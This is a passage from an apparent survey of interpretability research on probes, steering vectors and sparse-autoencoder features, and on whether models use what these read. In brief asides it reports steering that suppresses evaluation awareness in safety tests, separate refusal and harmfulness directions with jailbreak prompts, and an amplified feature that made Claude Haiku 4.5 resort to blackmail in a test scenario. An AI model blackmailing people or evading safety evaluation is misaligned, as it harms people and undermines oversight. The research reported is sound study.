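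In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) tested reading and steering with the same vectors. They studied chains of concepts such as Tokyo, Japan, Eastern Asia. For each parent concept, they used averaged Jacobians to find a direction in the activations of its children. To read a child's parent, they chose the parent whose vector had the largest dot product with the child's activation. To steer, they took a prompt such as "Paris is part of", subtracted the vector for France, added the one for Germany, and checked whether Germany became likelier than France.

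| Domain | Llama 3.2 3B, reading | Llama 3.2 3B, steering | Qwen3 14B, reading | Qwen3 14B, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 76% | 63% | 76% | 55% |
| Research topics | 69% | 14% | 58% | 12% |
| Persons | 92% | 69% | 85% | 25% |
| Organisations | 96% | 75% | 90% | 46% |
| Organisms | 90% | 65% | 80% | 12% |

Simple artefacts do not explain these figures. Reading accuracy fell below 2 per cent when the researchers shuffled the parent labels, and random vectors of the same length almost never steered Llama 3.1 8B. In that model, the researchers could often read parents in one domain using vectors built with a map from another, but steering with those vectors worked much less well and sometimes hardly at all.

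Sakata and colleagues kept only examples for which Qwen3 14B already gave the right parent, so the model must have been using some information about parents to answer. The low steering scores mean that these particular vectors failed to control the model's answers, not that the model does not use what it encodes about parents.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, found a similar split inside BAGEL, which can understand and generate images through separate paths that feed the same language model. For each path, they took the difference between the mean activations for text and for images, and removed part of that direction while BAGEL answered text-only questions. Removing part of the generation path's direction reduced accuracy on spatial tasks, such as following directions, by 16.8 points more than on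 logic tasks. Removing part of the understanding path's direction did not reduce accuracy more on spatial tasks than on logic tasks, although a probe using only that direction reached 73 per cent accuracy.

Removing more of the understanding path's information hurt spatial reasoning, but it hurt other abilities too. Deleting 16 directions lowered spatial accuracy by 19.7 points and logic accuracy by 32.3. BAGEL may therefore use this information in a form that overlaps with what it needs for general ability, and a test for selective damage cannot detect that use. Amplifying the same 16 directions after removing the generation path's direction restored 6.9 points on spatial tasks and 5.1 on logic, so they may also act as a partial backup. Removing the generation path's direction also affected more than spatial reasoning, cutting accuracy on a set of math word problems by 53.6 points.

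### Other copies and other tasks

One can dispute most of these null results by arguing that the network uses another copy of the information, or uses the information for another task. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) makes the first argument about probes for sentence structure. If a network stores the structure redundantly, a probe may rely on one copy while the later layers use another. Changing the probe's copy then wrongly suggests that the network ignores sentence structure. This argument is convincing against a test that removes a single direction, because new probes nearly always recover the information afterwards.

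Repeated deletion weakens the reply but does not refute it. In one of the parity networks, after 23 directions were deleted from the last layer, a new linear probe was only 51.4 per cent accurate, where guessing gives 50, and the network still solved the task. The network computes its answer from that layer's activation, so the parity must still have been there in a form that the probe could not read. The result therefore does not show that the network can do without the parity information.

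The direction itself may also be at fault. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, compared probes fitted with and without a penalty on large weights. When the activation's components are uncorrelated, the weight on each one is

weight = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the component's covariance with the target, σ² is its variance, λ is the strength of the penalty and n is the number of examples. Suppose one component has variance 4 and covariance 1, and another has variance 0.0001 and a chance covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.25 and 10, so the nearly constant component dominates. With λ/n = 0.1, they are about 0.24 and 0.01.

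Emneby and colleagues trained unpenalised and penalised probes to read people's birth years from Llama-2-7B. They then took the activation for one person and replaced its component along the probe's direction with another person's. With the unpenalised probe, the predicted decade was no closer to the second person's than without the intervention. With the penalised probe, the squared error fell by about half, almost as much as with a direction trained to change the answer. They chose the penalty by its effect on interventions, so the probe did not find this direction from the labels alone.

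Testing on held-out data would have shown that the birth-year probe was bad, but this test does not reliably show whether the model uses a probe's direction. In a small transformer, the unpenalised probe had about a tenth of the penalised probe's error on held-out data, yet its direction had no effect on the output.

Zhang and colleagues had similar trouble with Chameleon-30B, another multimodal model. A direction estimated from its embedding table or from synthetic image tokens had no selective effect in 19 settings. When they re-estimated the direction from real images, removing it lowered scores by 33.2 points more on spatial tasks than on logic tasks.

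Results on phrase boundaries in BERT support the argument about other tasks. In the main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, deleting information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for random deletion, and deleting it from the sixth layer did the most damage. Information may also matter for only some words, which is easy to miss in an average. With the word hidden, deleting part of speech lowered accuracy by 66 points on determiners such as "the" but only 9 on nouns.

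However, researchers can always try another task, so without some limit the reply would make it impossible to show that any information goes unused. The claim that a network does not use some information can only apply to a particular layer, output and range of inputs. Within those limits, the claim can be certain. For example, no path leads from the vision transformer's object tokens to the answer after the last attention step, so the information in those tokens cannot affect the answer from that point on.

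## Steering directions that change behaviour without showing what is represented

Researchers can also show that a direction influences behaviour without learning what it encodes. Most of the evidence for this comes from steering, which researchers use both to test theories about a model's internals and for practical purposes, such as suppressing evaluation awareness during a safety test. A steering vector that works influences behaviour by definition, but most steering experiments don't establish whether it works because the model represents the concept along that direction.

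### How a steering experiment works

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested contrastive activation addition, a common steering method, on four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The seven target behaviours included sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), refusal and hallucination.

For each behaviour, Raj collected questions with two opposed answers, 900 of them for sycophancy, and ran the model on both versions. The steering vector, like the refusal direction, is a difference of means, here taken at the answer:

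v = mean(h⁺ − h⁻)

h⁺ is the activation when the answer shows the behaviour, and h⁻ is the activation when it does not. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared the size of the difference between h⁺ and h⁻ with how well steering worked across 50 behaviours, and found no meaningful relationship.

The next choice is where to add the vector. Raj tried every layer on a separate set of questions, then tested the nine layers around the best one at strengths α from −2 to 2. The chosen layers lay 35 to 52 per cent of the way through three of the models and 63 to 70 per cent of the way through the fourth. Because activations differ in length between layers and models, Raj also expressed each strength relative to them:

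η = ‖αv‖ / mean ‖h‖

A push of length 3 on activations of average length 30 gives η = 0.1.

To score behaviour, Raj measured the share of the two answers' total probability that the model gave to the answer showing the behaviour. To limit side effects, Raj accepted a steering strength only if the model had probably lost no more than a set number of points on any of three general benchmarks. Raj then tested the best acceptable strength on new questions. The average gain in probability barely changed, from 0.125 to 0.124, but side effects did not stay within the limit as reliably. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 steering settings passed both tests on new data. With a limit of 1 point, only 9 of 24 did, although that limit is so strict that sampling noise may explain some of the failures.

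Benchmarks can miss damage to fluency. At the 3-point settings, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by an average of 6.6 per cent. Accuracy on a set of math word problems fell by an average of about 10 points, though the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 settings. Raj also had a language model rate how strongly free-form answers showed each behaviour, from 0 to 4.

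| Behaviour | Steered against it | Not steered | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved in the intended direction both ways, so success on multiple-choice questions does not guarantee control over what a model writes.

Raj compared each steering vector with three kinds of random vector:

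- A random vector of the same length tests whether any push of that size would have the same effect.
- A label-shuffled vector comes from the same examples, but with h⁺ and h⁻ swapped in about half of the pairs. It tests whether the examples and the averaging procedure produce the effect without the labels.
- A third random vector has its strength adjusted until it disturbs predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vector does. It tests whether general disruption explains the effect.

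The average gain was close to zero for all three, so the direction of the steering vector matters. But the vector is a difference of means, so it can include unintended differences between its two sets of examples, and comparing it with random vectors cannot show which difference changed the behaviour.

### Following the letter instead of the meaning

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, found an unintended difference of this kind. They used a dataset of questions about whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. They computed their steering vectors with A always standing for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors. A vector that carries the meaning "expected" should favour whichever letter now stands for it, while a vector that carries the letter should still favour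 C.

Under the original assignment of letters to answers, steering raised the target answer's log-likelihood relative to the alternative by 4.63, averaged over four models. Across the five other assignments, the gain was 3.00 to 4.13 when measured by the original letters, but only −0.97 to 2.18 when measured by meaning. Gao and colleagues had already subtracted the effect of random vectors of the same length, so that control would not have revealed that the gain followed the letters more than the meaning.

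They next used gradients to find the directions, at most 16, that most affected the model's choice between letters. The part of the steering vector within these directions had 15.4 per cent of the vector's squared length but produced 96.3 per cent of its effect on the letters. The rest of the vector produced about 1 per cent. When they computed the vector from activations taken before the answer options appeared, the effect on the letters almost vanished.

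Steering does not always fail in this way. On a dataset of moral judgements about actions, the vectors followed the meaning under all five new assignments. Researchers therefore have to test each vector, and one easy test is to change the answer format.

### Different vectors with the same effect

Most of Gao and colleagues' vector had almost no effect on the output they measured, so they could have changed that part considerably without noticing a difference. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, turn this into a general argument. For small pushes, a vector v changes the outputs by Jv, where J is the Jacobian. If another vector u satisfies Ju = 0, then

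J(v + u) = Jv + Ju = Jv

The vectors v and v + u then have the same first-order effect, so testing that effect cannot show which one is the model's own direction for a concept. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available tests cannot distinguish. A steering test can at best identify the class that v belongs to.

This is why raising B by one had the same effect as raising C by two in the three-number network, although only C encodes the concept. The two changes differ by u = (0, 1, −2), and J = (0, 2, 1), so Ju = 0.

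The vectors u with Ju = 0 make up the null space of J, and its size depends on how many outputs one measures. With a single output, such as the difference between two logits, J has one row. If the model's activations have 4,096 entries, the null space then has at least 4,095 dimensions. Each further output can remove one dimension. If the three-number network also gave B as an output, only multiples of (1, 0, 0) would remain in the null space, and a third output equal to A would leave only the zero vector. A language model has tens of thousands of logits, many more than its activations have entries, so if one measures all of them, the null space may contain only the zero vector. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so for v and v + u to be equivalent on every prompt, u would have to be in the null space for every prompt.

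An approximate version of the argument is more plausible. Shafran and Geva found a few dozen influential directions, which leaves many others with little effect, at least within a given context.

Venkatesh and Kurapath collected activations on 200 prompts and counted the singular values of their covariance matrix above 0.01, instead of computing the null space of J. They found 57 to 63 in a Llama model with 4,096 dimensions and 116 to 139 in a Qwen model with 2,048, and treated all the remaining dimensions as inert. This method finds the directions in which activations vary, not those that affect the output. With 200 prompts, a covariance matrix can have at most 199 non-zero singular values, however the network uses its activations. The method would also class B as inert because B never varies, even though B has the largest gradient in the network. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that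 they did not check whether their null space matches the Jacobian's.

In their main experiment, Venkatesh and Kurapath steered the two models on five traits, such as formality and sentiment. They compared text produced with v to text produced with v plus a random vector at right angles to it. They measured the effect with Cohen's d, the difference between the average trait scores divided by the spread of the scores. It averaged 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, and values below 0.2 are usually considered negligible. In a separate test, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to more variable classifier scores, but a larger spread would lower d for a given difference in averages.

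Even the small values are weak evidence, because the combined vector still contains all of v and Raj's controls had already shown that random vectors barely change a chosen behaviour. The logits are more informative, because adding a vector from the null space would leave them unchanged. In Llama, adding the random vector moved the logits 54 to 84 per cent as far as v had moved them from their unsteered values; in Qwen, the range was 85 to 105 per cent. So the added vectors changed the output, but not the trait that the classifiers measured.

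Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that switching from v to v + u changed the logits only 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as switching from v to an unrelated random vector of the same length. Most of this difference follows from the distances between the vectors. If v and u both have length 1, then v and v + u are 1 apart, while v and a random vector, which is nearly at right angles to it, are about √2 apart. If the logits were equally sensitive to every direction, the ratio would be 1/√2, or about 0.71. Qwen's ratios ranged from 0.67 to 0.73.

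The argument therefore holds for a single trait score, which is often all a steering study reports. The experiments do not show that different vectors produce the same output overall.

### Hundreds of vectors that make a model write code

Jacob G-W (2024) reports an informal experiment in *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*. An automatic search had found a vector that made a small Qwen model answer in Python code when added at layer 8. Jacob G-W then searched for a vector at right angles to the first that produced similar activations at layer 16. Repeating the search, with each new vector at right angles to all the earlier ones, produced over 800 vectors that made the model write code, in an activation space with only 2,048 dimensions.

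The new vectors had lengths of about 20, compared with 7 for the original, and those tested at length 7 did not work. One possible explanation is that the model has a single direction g for code, and that a vector works if its component along g is large enough. The squared cosines between g and a set of mutually perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1, so if 800 vectors share this equally, each has a cosine of at most √(1/800), or about 0.035. At length 20, that gives a component of about 0.7 along g. The original vector, at length 7, would have the same component if its cosine with g were 0.1.

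This would explain both the number of vectors and their length, but then the average of several such vectors should also produce code, because it has the same component along g as they do. The average of the first 20 did not. The average of n orthogonal vectors of equal length is √n times shorter than each of them, and when Jacob G-W scaled the averages back up, they produced code again. The effect must therefore depend on more than the component along one direction. The layers between 8 and 16 are non-linear and can turn very different steering vectors into similar activations.

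The model seems unlikely to have 800 separate representations of code. Jacob G-W was unsure what the vectors were, but suggested checking whether any of them are strongly present when the model writes code unprompted. That would test whether the model's own activations use these directions, which steering alone cannot do.

### Judging a request and refusing it

Researchers can learn more about what a vector represents by testing it in cases where competing explanations predict different behaviour. Gao and colleagues did this by reassigning letters. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) did it for the refusal direction, which researchers had often assumed also represents harmfulness.

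Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes fixed formatting after the request. At the first position, activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, even when the model wrongly accepted or refused it. At the second, they grouped mainly by whether the model refused. The researchers used differences between group averages to get a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second.

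Zhao and colleagues report a cosine of only about 0.1 between the two directions in Llama 2. This is weak evidence that the directions do different things, partly because they come from different positions. Cosines also predict influence poorly. When Raj steered one behaviour and measured the effect on another, that effect had a correlation of only 0.29 with the cosine between the two behaviours' vectors.

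Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates could not distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" for yes or "No" for no. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

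Adding the refusal direction pushed the answer to "No" even for harmful requests, where the correct answer was "Certainly". This suggests that the direction promotes words associated with refusal, whereas the unchanged "No" alone could have meant that it had no effect on this task. Adding the harmfulness direction led the model to refuse when it was responding to a request and to answer "Certainly" when it was judging one. A change in the model's judgement of the request can explain both results, but a preference for particular words cannot easily do so. The results are therefore fairly good evidence that the harmfulness direction encodes content that the model uses.

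A reader suggested in the discussion of the post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* that the refusal direction may elicit refusal words without making the model decline to answer in any deeper sense, and the researchers agreed. The post also reports that activations still marked some jailbreak prompts as harmful when the model complied, so a model's compliance doesn't show that it failed to recognise the harm. *HARC* (2026) builds on this separation with a fine-tuning method that links the harmfulness and refusal directions.

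### Pushes beyond the normal range of activations

Steering can also change behaviour by putting the model in a state that ordinary text never produces. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) observes that a steering vector often has to be at least as long as the activation. The later layers learned to process normal activations and may respond unpredictably to others. In one of the paper's examples, steering a model towards terms about scientific testing made it repeat "the determination of the method" over and over. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reports that as steering strength increases, the intended effect levels off while perplexity and repetition get sharply worse.

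Luo and colleagues trained a second network on a billion activations to learn what normal ones look like. They added noise to each steered activation and used this network to remove the noise, which moved the activation back towards the normal range. The text became more fluent for the same amount of steering, so some of the fluency lost in steering was due to leaving the normal range, not to the concept itself. But the correction also changes the activation in ways the researcher did not choose, so the result no longer shows the effect of the steering vector alone.

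Large pushes also limit the argument about null spaces, because they add the curvature term that makes attribution patching inaccurate, here ½α²vᵀHv. If Ju = 0, replacing v with v + u leaves the first-order effect unchanged but adds α²(vᵀHu + ½uᵀHu), so two vectors that are equivalent for small pushes can have different effects when α is large. Curvature matters in practice too. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, removed the most sharply curved part of their steering vectors. This typically shortened the vectors by less than 3 per cent but reduced the curvature along them by a median factor of four. Steering along the sharp directions reversed the intended behaviour 53 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the condition.

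### Following the curve of natural activations

For some concepts, even a moderate push in a straight line moves activations outside their normal range. Suppose a model represents the days of the week as seven equally spaced points on a circle of radius 1. The midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre, where no day's activations lie. The halfway point along the shorter arc is on the circle, between Tuesday and Wednesday.

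In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested paths of this kind in Llama 3.1 8B, using questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They reduced the activations to 64 dimensions, averaged them for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve, the activation manifold, through the averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's normal output probabilities. Across four tasks, distances along the two curves correlated at 0.89 to 0.999. Straight-line distances between activations correlated less well with distances along the output curve, at 0.36 to 0.89.

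They then replaced the model's activation with successive points along either the activation curve or a straight line. The most likely answer moved through the days in order along the curve, but jumped between non-adjacent days along the straight line. The table shows how far the outputs deviated from the normal output curve, where lower is better.

| Task | Curved path | Straight path | Fit of reverse search | Fit of straight line |
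|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

It is not very surprising that normal activations lead to normal outputs, especially at layer 28 of 32, where the answer may already be largely determined. The reverse search is a harder test, in which Wurgaft and colleagues started with a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it. The last two columns give the R² between the activation curve and either the path they found or a straight line, where 1 is a perfect match. The path they found matched the activation curve better than the straight line did in every task, though only moderately well for ages.

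This method links content and influence better than a single steering vector does, because researchers know which answer each part of the curve corresponds to and can check that the output changes to match. It needs a concept whose values have a known arrangement, and it is less clear how to apply it to something like honesty.

Staying close to natural activations also does not separate information the model uses from information that only accompanies it. In the three-number network, a natural path moves A together with C, just as the mean difference did. The reverse search might not show that A has no effect, because Wurgaft and colleagues limited it to the 32 dimensions in which activations varied most. With the same limit, a search in the three-number network could move only along (1, 0, 1), so it would recover the natural path perfectly, including the movement of A.

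## Dictionary features that detect a concept and features that produce it

Researchers usually label an SAE feature based on the passages where it is most active. Its activity depends on the encoder, but researchers steer with its decoder vector. A feature that is active on text about hair may get the label "hair", but this labelling method doesn't test whether adding the feature's decoder vector makes a model write about hair.

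### Input scores and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two roles separately. They took 100 random features from each layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. They normalised each feature's decoder vector and multiplied it by the matrix that turns the last activation into logits. This method, called the logit lens, skips the layers between the feature and the output. The 20 tokens with the highest logits form the feature's token list.

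The input score compares this list with the text that activates the feature. The researchers collected between 20 and 100 sentences that activate the feature strongly and took the most active token from each:

input score = share of these tokens that are on the feature's list

One feature at layer 8 has forms of the word "primary" at the top of its list. Its input score of 0.822 is consistent with 37 matches in 45 sentences.

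For the output score, they ran the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raised the feature's value by ten times the largest feature value on that prompt. They then found the highest-ranked token from the feature's list among the model's predictions. If r is its rank, p its probability and V the number of tokens in the vocabulary, then

P = (1 − r/V) × p

output score = P with the push − P without it

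Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so the bracketed term is close to 1 for any token near the top, and the score is roughly the gain in probability. A feature at layer 22 with "hair" at the top of its list has an output score of 0.808, so a token from its list had a probability of about 81 per cent after the push. The "primary" feature scored only 0.000005.

The two features also behaved differently when the researchers steered longer texts. At a suitable strength, the "hair" feature produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. The "primary" feature had no visible effect at moderate strength, and at high strength it made the model repeat "school".

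### Features for the current word and for the next one

Arad and colleagues point out that the model wrote "school" as if the previous word had been "primary". If so, the feature encodes the word the model has just read, and later layers use that information to predict the next word. A low output score then shows that a feature is bad at making the model produce the word it encodes, but the model may still use that information.

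In the first half of both models' layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. In between, both scores were low. Few features scored high on both.

This is partly because both scores use the same token list. A feature can score high on both only if it is active on a word and promotes that same word as the next one, and ordinary text rarely repeats a word immediately. A feature that is active on "Paris" and promotes "France" would have an input score near zero, although it detects Paris. Low scores in the middle layers are also hard to interpret, because the logit lens may give misleading results for features whose effects depend on later layers.

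The few features with high scores on both measures were not especially good for steering. One had "contact" as its top token, but when the researchers amplified it, the model kept writing "lenses". Features with high input scores tended to produce words that often occur alongside their top token, whatever their output score. Like the "primary" feature, they seem to make the model continue from a word that is not in the text.

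Choosing features by output score improved steering. Arad and colleagues counted how many words from a feature's list appeared in each 20-token continuation. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 across all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 among those with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Features from later layers averaged about 0.8 before filtering, so favouring those layers does not explain the whole gain. But part of the gain follows from the method itself, because the output score and the measure of success use the same list of words.

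### Detecting and steering the same concepts

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) gives a better test because it has an independent measure of success. It compares methods for detecting and steering the same concepts, using 500 concepts from the labels of SAE features at each of two layers in two Gemma 2 chat models. For each concept, a language model wrote responses that included it, and ordinary responses served as negative examples. Methods that needed training used 144 examples per concept.

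In the detection test, each method scored every token of a response, and the highest token score became the response's score. Some negative examples were made difficult by using a related word in another sense. In the steering test, a language model gave each steered response three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, how relevant it was to the instruction and how fluent it was. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 gives 0, so a method can't score well by forcing in the concept if the response becomes nonsense.

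Mean differences and linear probes used the same vector to detect a concept and to steer toward it, while SAEs used the encoder to detect and the decoder to steer. Mean differences were among the best detectors, but SAEs were not competitive at either task. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered best. The table gives steering scores for the 9-billion-parameter model, including a later rerun by Arad and colleagues.

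| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Mean difference | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature with the concept's label | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| Rerun: SAE features, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Rerun: output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Rerun: output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

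ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single vector both to detect a concept and to steer towards it. For the fifth row, they used the labelled training examples to find the SAE feature that best detected each concept. This feature detected the concept better than the one that had supplied the label, but steering with it worked no better.

Arad and colleagues describe their result as a nearly threefold improvement that makes SAEs competitive with supervised methods. Much of that improvement was present before they filtered any features, especially at layer 31, where the unfiltered score rose from 0.140 to 0.387. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may have caused this rise. Within their own run, filtering raised the score by 86 per cent at layer 20 and 21 per cent at layer 31.

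They also did not rerun the other methods. Their filtered average excludes every concept whose feature failed the filter, while the averages for the other methods include all concepts. Their results are good evidence that the output score helps pick features that steer, but much weaker evidence that SAEs now match trained methods.

### Clear labels and side effects

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) ranked whole SAEs by how interpretable their features were and by how well they steered. The rank correlation, Kendall's τ, was about 0.30, which means that, ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE also steered better in 65 per cent of pairs. The correlation was strongest for SAEs with few active features per input, and it weakened or even reversed as that number grew. Because the study compared whole SAEs, it provides little evidence about individual features. An SAE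 could rank high on both measures if one set of its features were easy to label and a different set steered well.

*Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that a feature whose decoder vector is similar to many others needs a smaller push to change refusal than an isolated feature does. Pushing along one vector in such a cluster also moves the activation along its neighbours, so part of the effect of steering an easily steered feature may come from other features.

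A feature that seems to stand for a single concept can also have widespread side effects. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences from a grammar, so they knew each sentence's voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained SAEs on activations from two small language models. Most features tracked no more than one of the four concepts, but each concept was spread over many features. Probes that predicted a concept from the features kept improving until they used at least ten features.

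To steer, Mueller and colleagues did not simply choose the feature most correlated with each concept, because Arad and colleagues had found that such features often steer badly. They chose the one with the highest gradient × activation and set it to five times its maximum value. Probes on the last layer then measured how much each concept changed:

selectivity = size of the change in the target ÷ total size of the changes in the other concepts

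When the concepts were almost uncorrelated in the training sentences, average selectivity was only 0.25 to 0.33, meaning that the unintended changes added up to roughly three or four times the intended one. That total covers several tenses, sentiments and subject areas, so a typical side effect was smaller than the main effect, but side effects were common. Setting a feature to five times its maximum takes the activation outside its normal range, which may have caused some of these side effects.

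The side effects were predictable. When Mueller and colleagues steered with two features together, the change in a concept was almost exactly the sum of the changes that each feature caused alone (R² of 0.93 to 1.00). In principle, someone could use one feature to cancel another's side effect. But a feature that doesn't interact with another can still change more than one concept. If one feature raises positive sentiment by 3 and past tense by 2, and another raises only past tense by 4, together they raise past tense by 6, which is exactly the sum even though the first feature changes both concepts.

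### The same feature in different contexts

These averages hide how much one feature's effect can change from prompt to prompt. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, introduced feature-effect geometry analysis to study this. They removed the same feature in up to 64 contexts where it was active, and recorded the change in the logits each time:

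Δ = logits(ĥ − zd) − logits(ĥ)

Here ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction of the activation, z is the feature's value and d is its decoder vector. Using the reconstruction in both runs keeps the SAE's errors out of the comparison. The change to the activation always lies along d, but the change in the logits also depends on the later layers and the rest of the prompt. To measure how consistent the logit changes were, Hoang and colleagues averaged the cosine between them over all pairs of contexts.

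Suppose removing a feature for France lowers the logit of "France" by 1 in two different prompts and changes nothing else. The two logit changes are identical, so their cosine is 1. Suppose a model uses another feature to copy a word from earlier in the prompt, and removing it lowers only the logit of "apple" by 1 in one prompt and only the logit of "car" by 1 in another. Written as (apple, car), the changes are (−1, 0) and (0, −1), so their cosine is 0, even though the feature copies an earlier word both times. Hoang and colleagues call the first kind of feature value-like and the second pointer-like.

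They looked for pointer-like features in Gemma-2-2B by selecting those that were active in at least 90 per cent of correctly solved examples of tasks such as copying. In a task that required matching trigger words to labels, removing nine of these features together cut accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while removing nine other features of similar activity left it at 93.6 per cent on average. But only 3 of the 239 features selected across tasks and SAEs had effects in a consistent direction.

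For value-like features, a trained mask selected features that help change a city's country, for example from France to Japan, without changing its other attributes. The table includes only features with at least eight usable contexts. The last column counts features whose effects varied within a low-dimensional pattern.

| Type of SAE | Features analysed | One consistent direction | Low-dimensional pattern |
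|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 (14.0%) |
| Top-k | 1,167 | 14 | 424 (36.3%) |
| Matryoshka batch top-k | 1,750 | 6 | 530 (30.3%) |

Consistent directions were rare here as well, though this may be partly due to how the features were selected. For the ReLU SAE, the mask kept 12,900 features, about a fifth of the dictionary, and many of them probably have little to do with countries.

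The measure is also strict because it covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose removing a feature always lowers the logit for "France" by 3 and also changes each of 256,000 other logits by 0.01, up or down at random in each context. The change to "France" contributes 9 to the squared length of the effect, and the random changes contribute 256,000 × 0.0001 = 25.6. The expected cosine between the effects in two contexts is then 9/34.6, or about 0.26, even though the effect on "France" never varies. The analysis therefore shows that one vector rarely describes a feature's full effect on the output, but the feature's effect on the word of interest may still be reliable.

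Tracing a feature's connections to later features can help predict where it will have an effect. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, describe two features from a related type of dictionary. Both are active on "green" in a question about the colour of grass, and the logit lens gives green-related words for both. Suppressing one changes the model's answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other has no effect. The second feature connects mostly to later features for hexadecimal colour codes. When the researchers ask for the hex value of green instead, suppressing this second feature changes the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

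Goel and colleagues then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. A language model tried to rank that feature first, on a scale where 0 is a perfect result and random guessing averages 0.5. With only the passages that activated each feature, it scored 0.457. Adding the logit lens words barely helped (0.446), while adding the connected features instead brought the score to 0.381. All three together gave 0.355. This is a small, preliminary test, and even the best score is closer to random guessing than to a perfect result. Auditors also have to find the influential feature among similar ones. Among several features related to desperation, Goel and colleagues found only one that made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a test scenario when they amplified it.

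### Labelling neurons by what they write

In November 2026, two studies applied similar ideas to neurons, the hidden units inside a transformer's MLP layers. Neurons are special in a way that the axes of the residual stream are not, because the network applies a non-linear function to each neuron separately. Each neuron has a fixed output vector, which the layer scales by the neuron's activation and adds to the residual stream. Researchers had largely moved from neurons to SAEs because many neurons are active on several unrelated kinds of text.

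Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, labelled neurons by their outputs as well as by what activates them. They used the J-lens, which labels a vector with the words it makes more likely. One neuron at layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel, and it promotes "John" in both cases. An automated description based on the text that activates the neuron does not mention the name. The sign of the activation also matters, because when it is negative, as it is in these cases, the layer adds the reverse of the neuron's output vector.

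A neuron that seems to mix unrelated topics can therefore have a single, simple effect. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. But an output label leaves out part of what a neuron's activation may reveal about the input. For example, "John" accurately describes what this neuron writes, but not its response to questions about password cracking.

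In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) combined both kinds of evidence by tracing which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output. Most neurons in a Qwen model had a single role or one role that accounted for most of their effect. Given a written description of a neuron, a language model could distinguish text that activates it from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. A model could also use the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations well enough to undo 73 per cent of the recoverable damage from ablating it. This second test is more informative about influence because it checks whether the description captures the activity that the rest of the network depends on.

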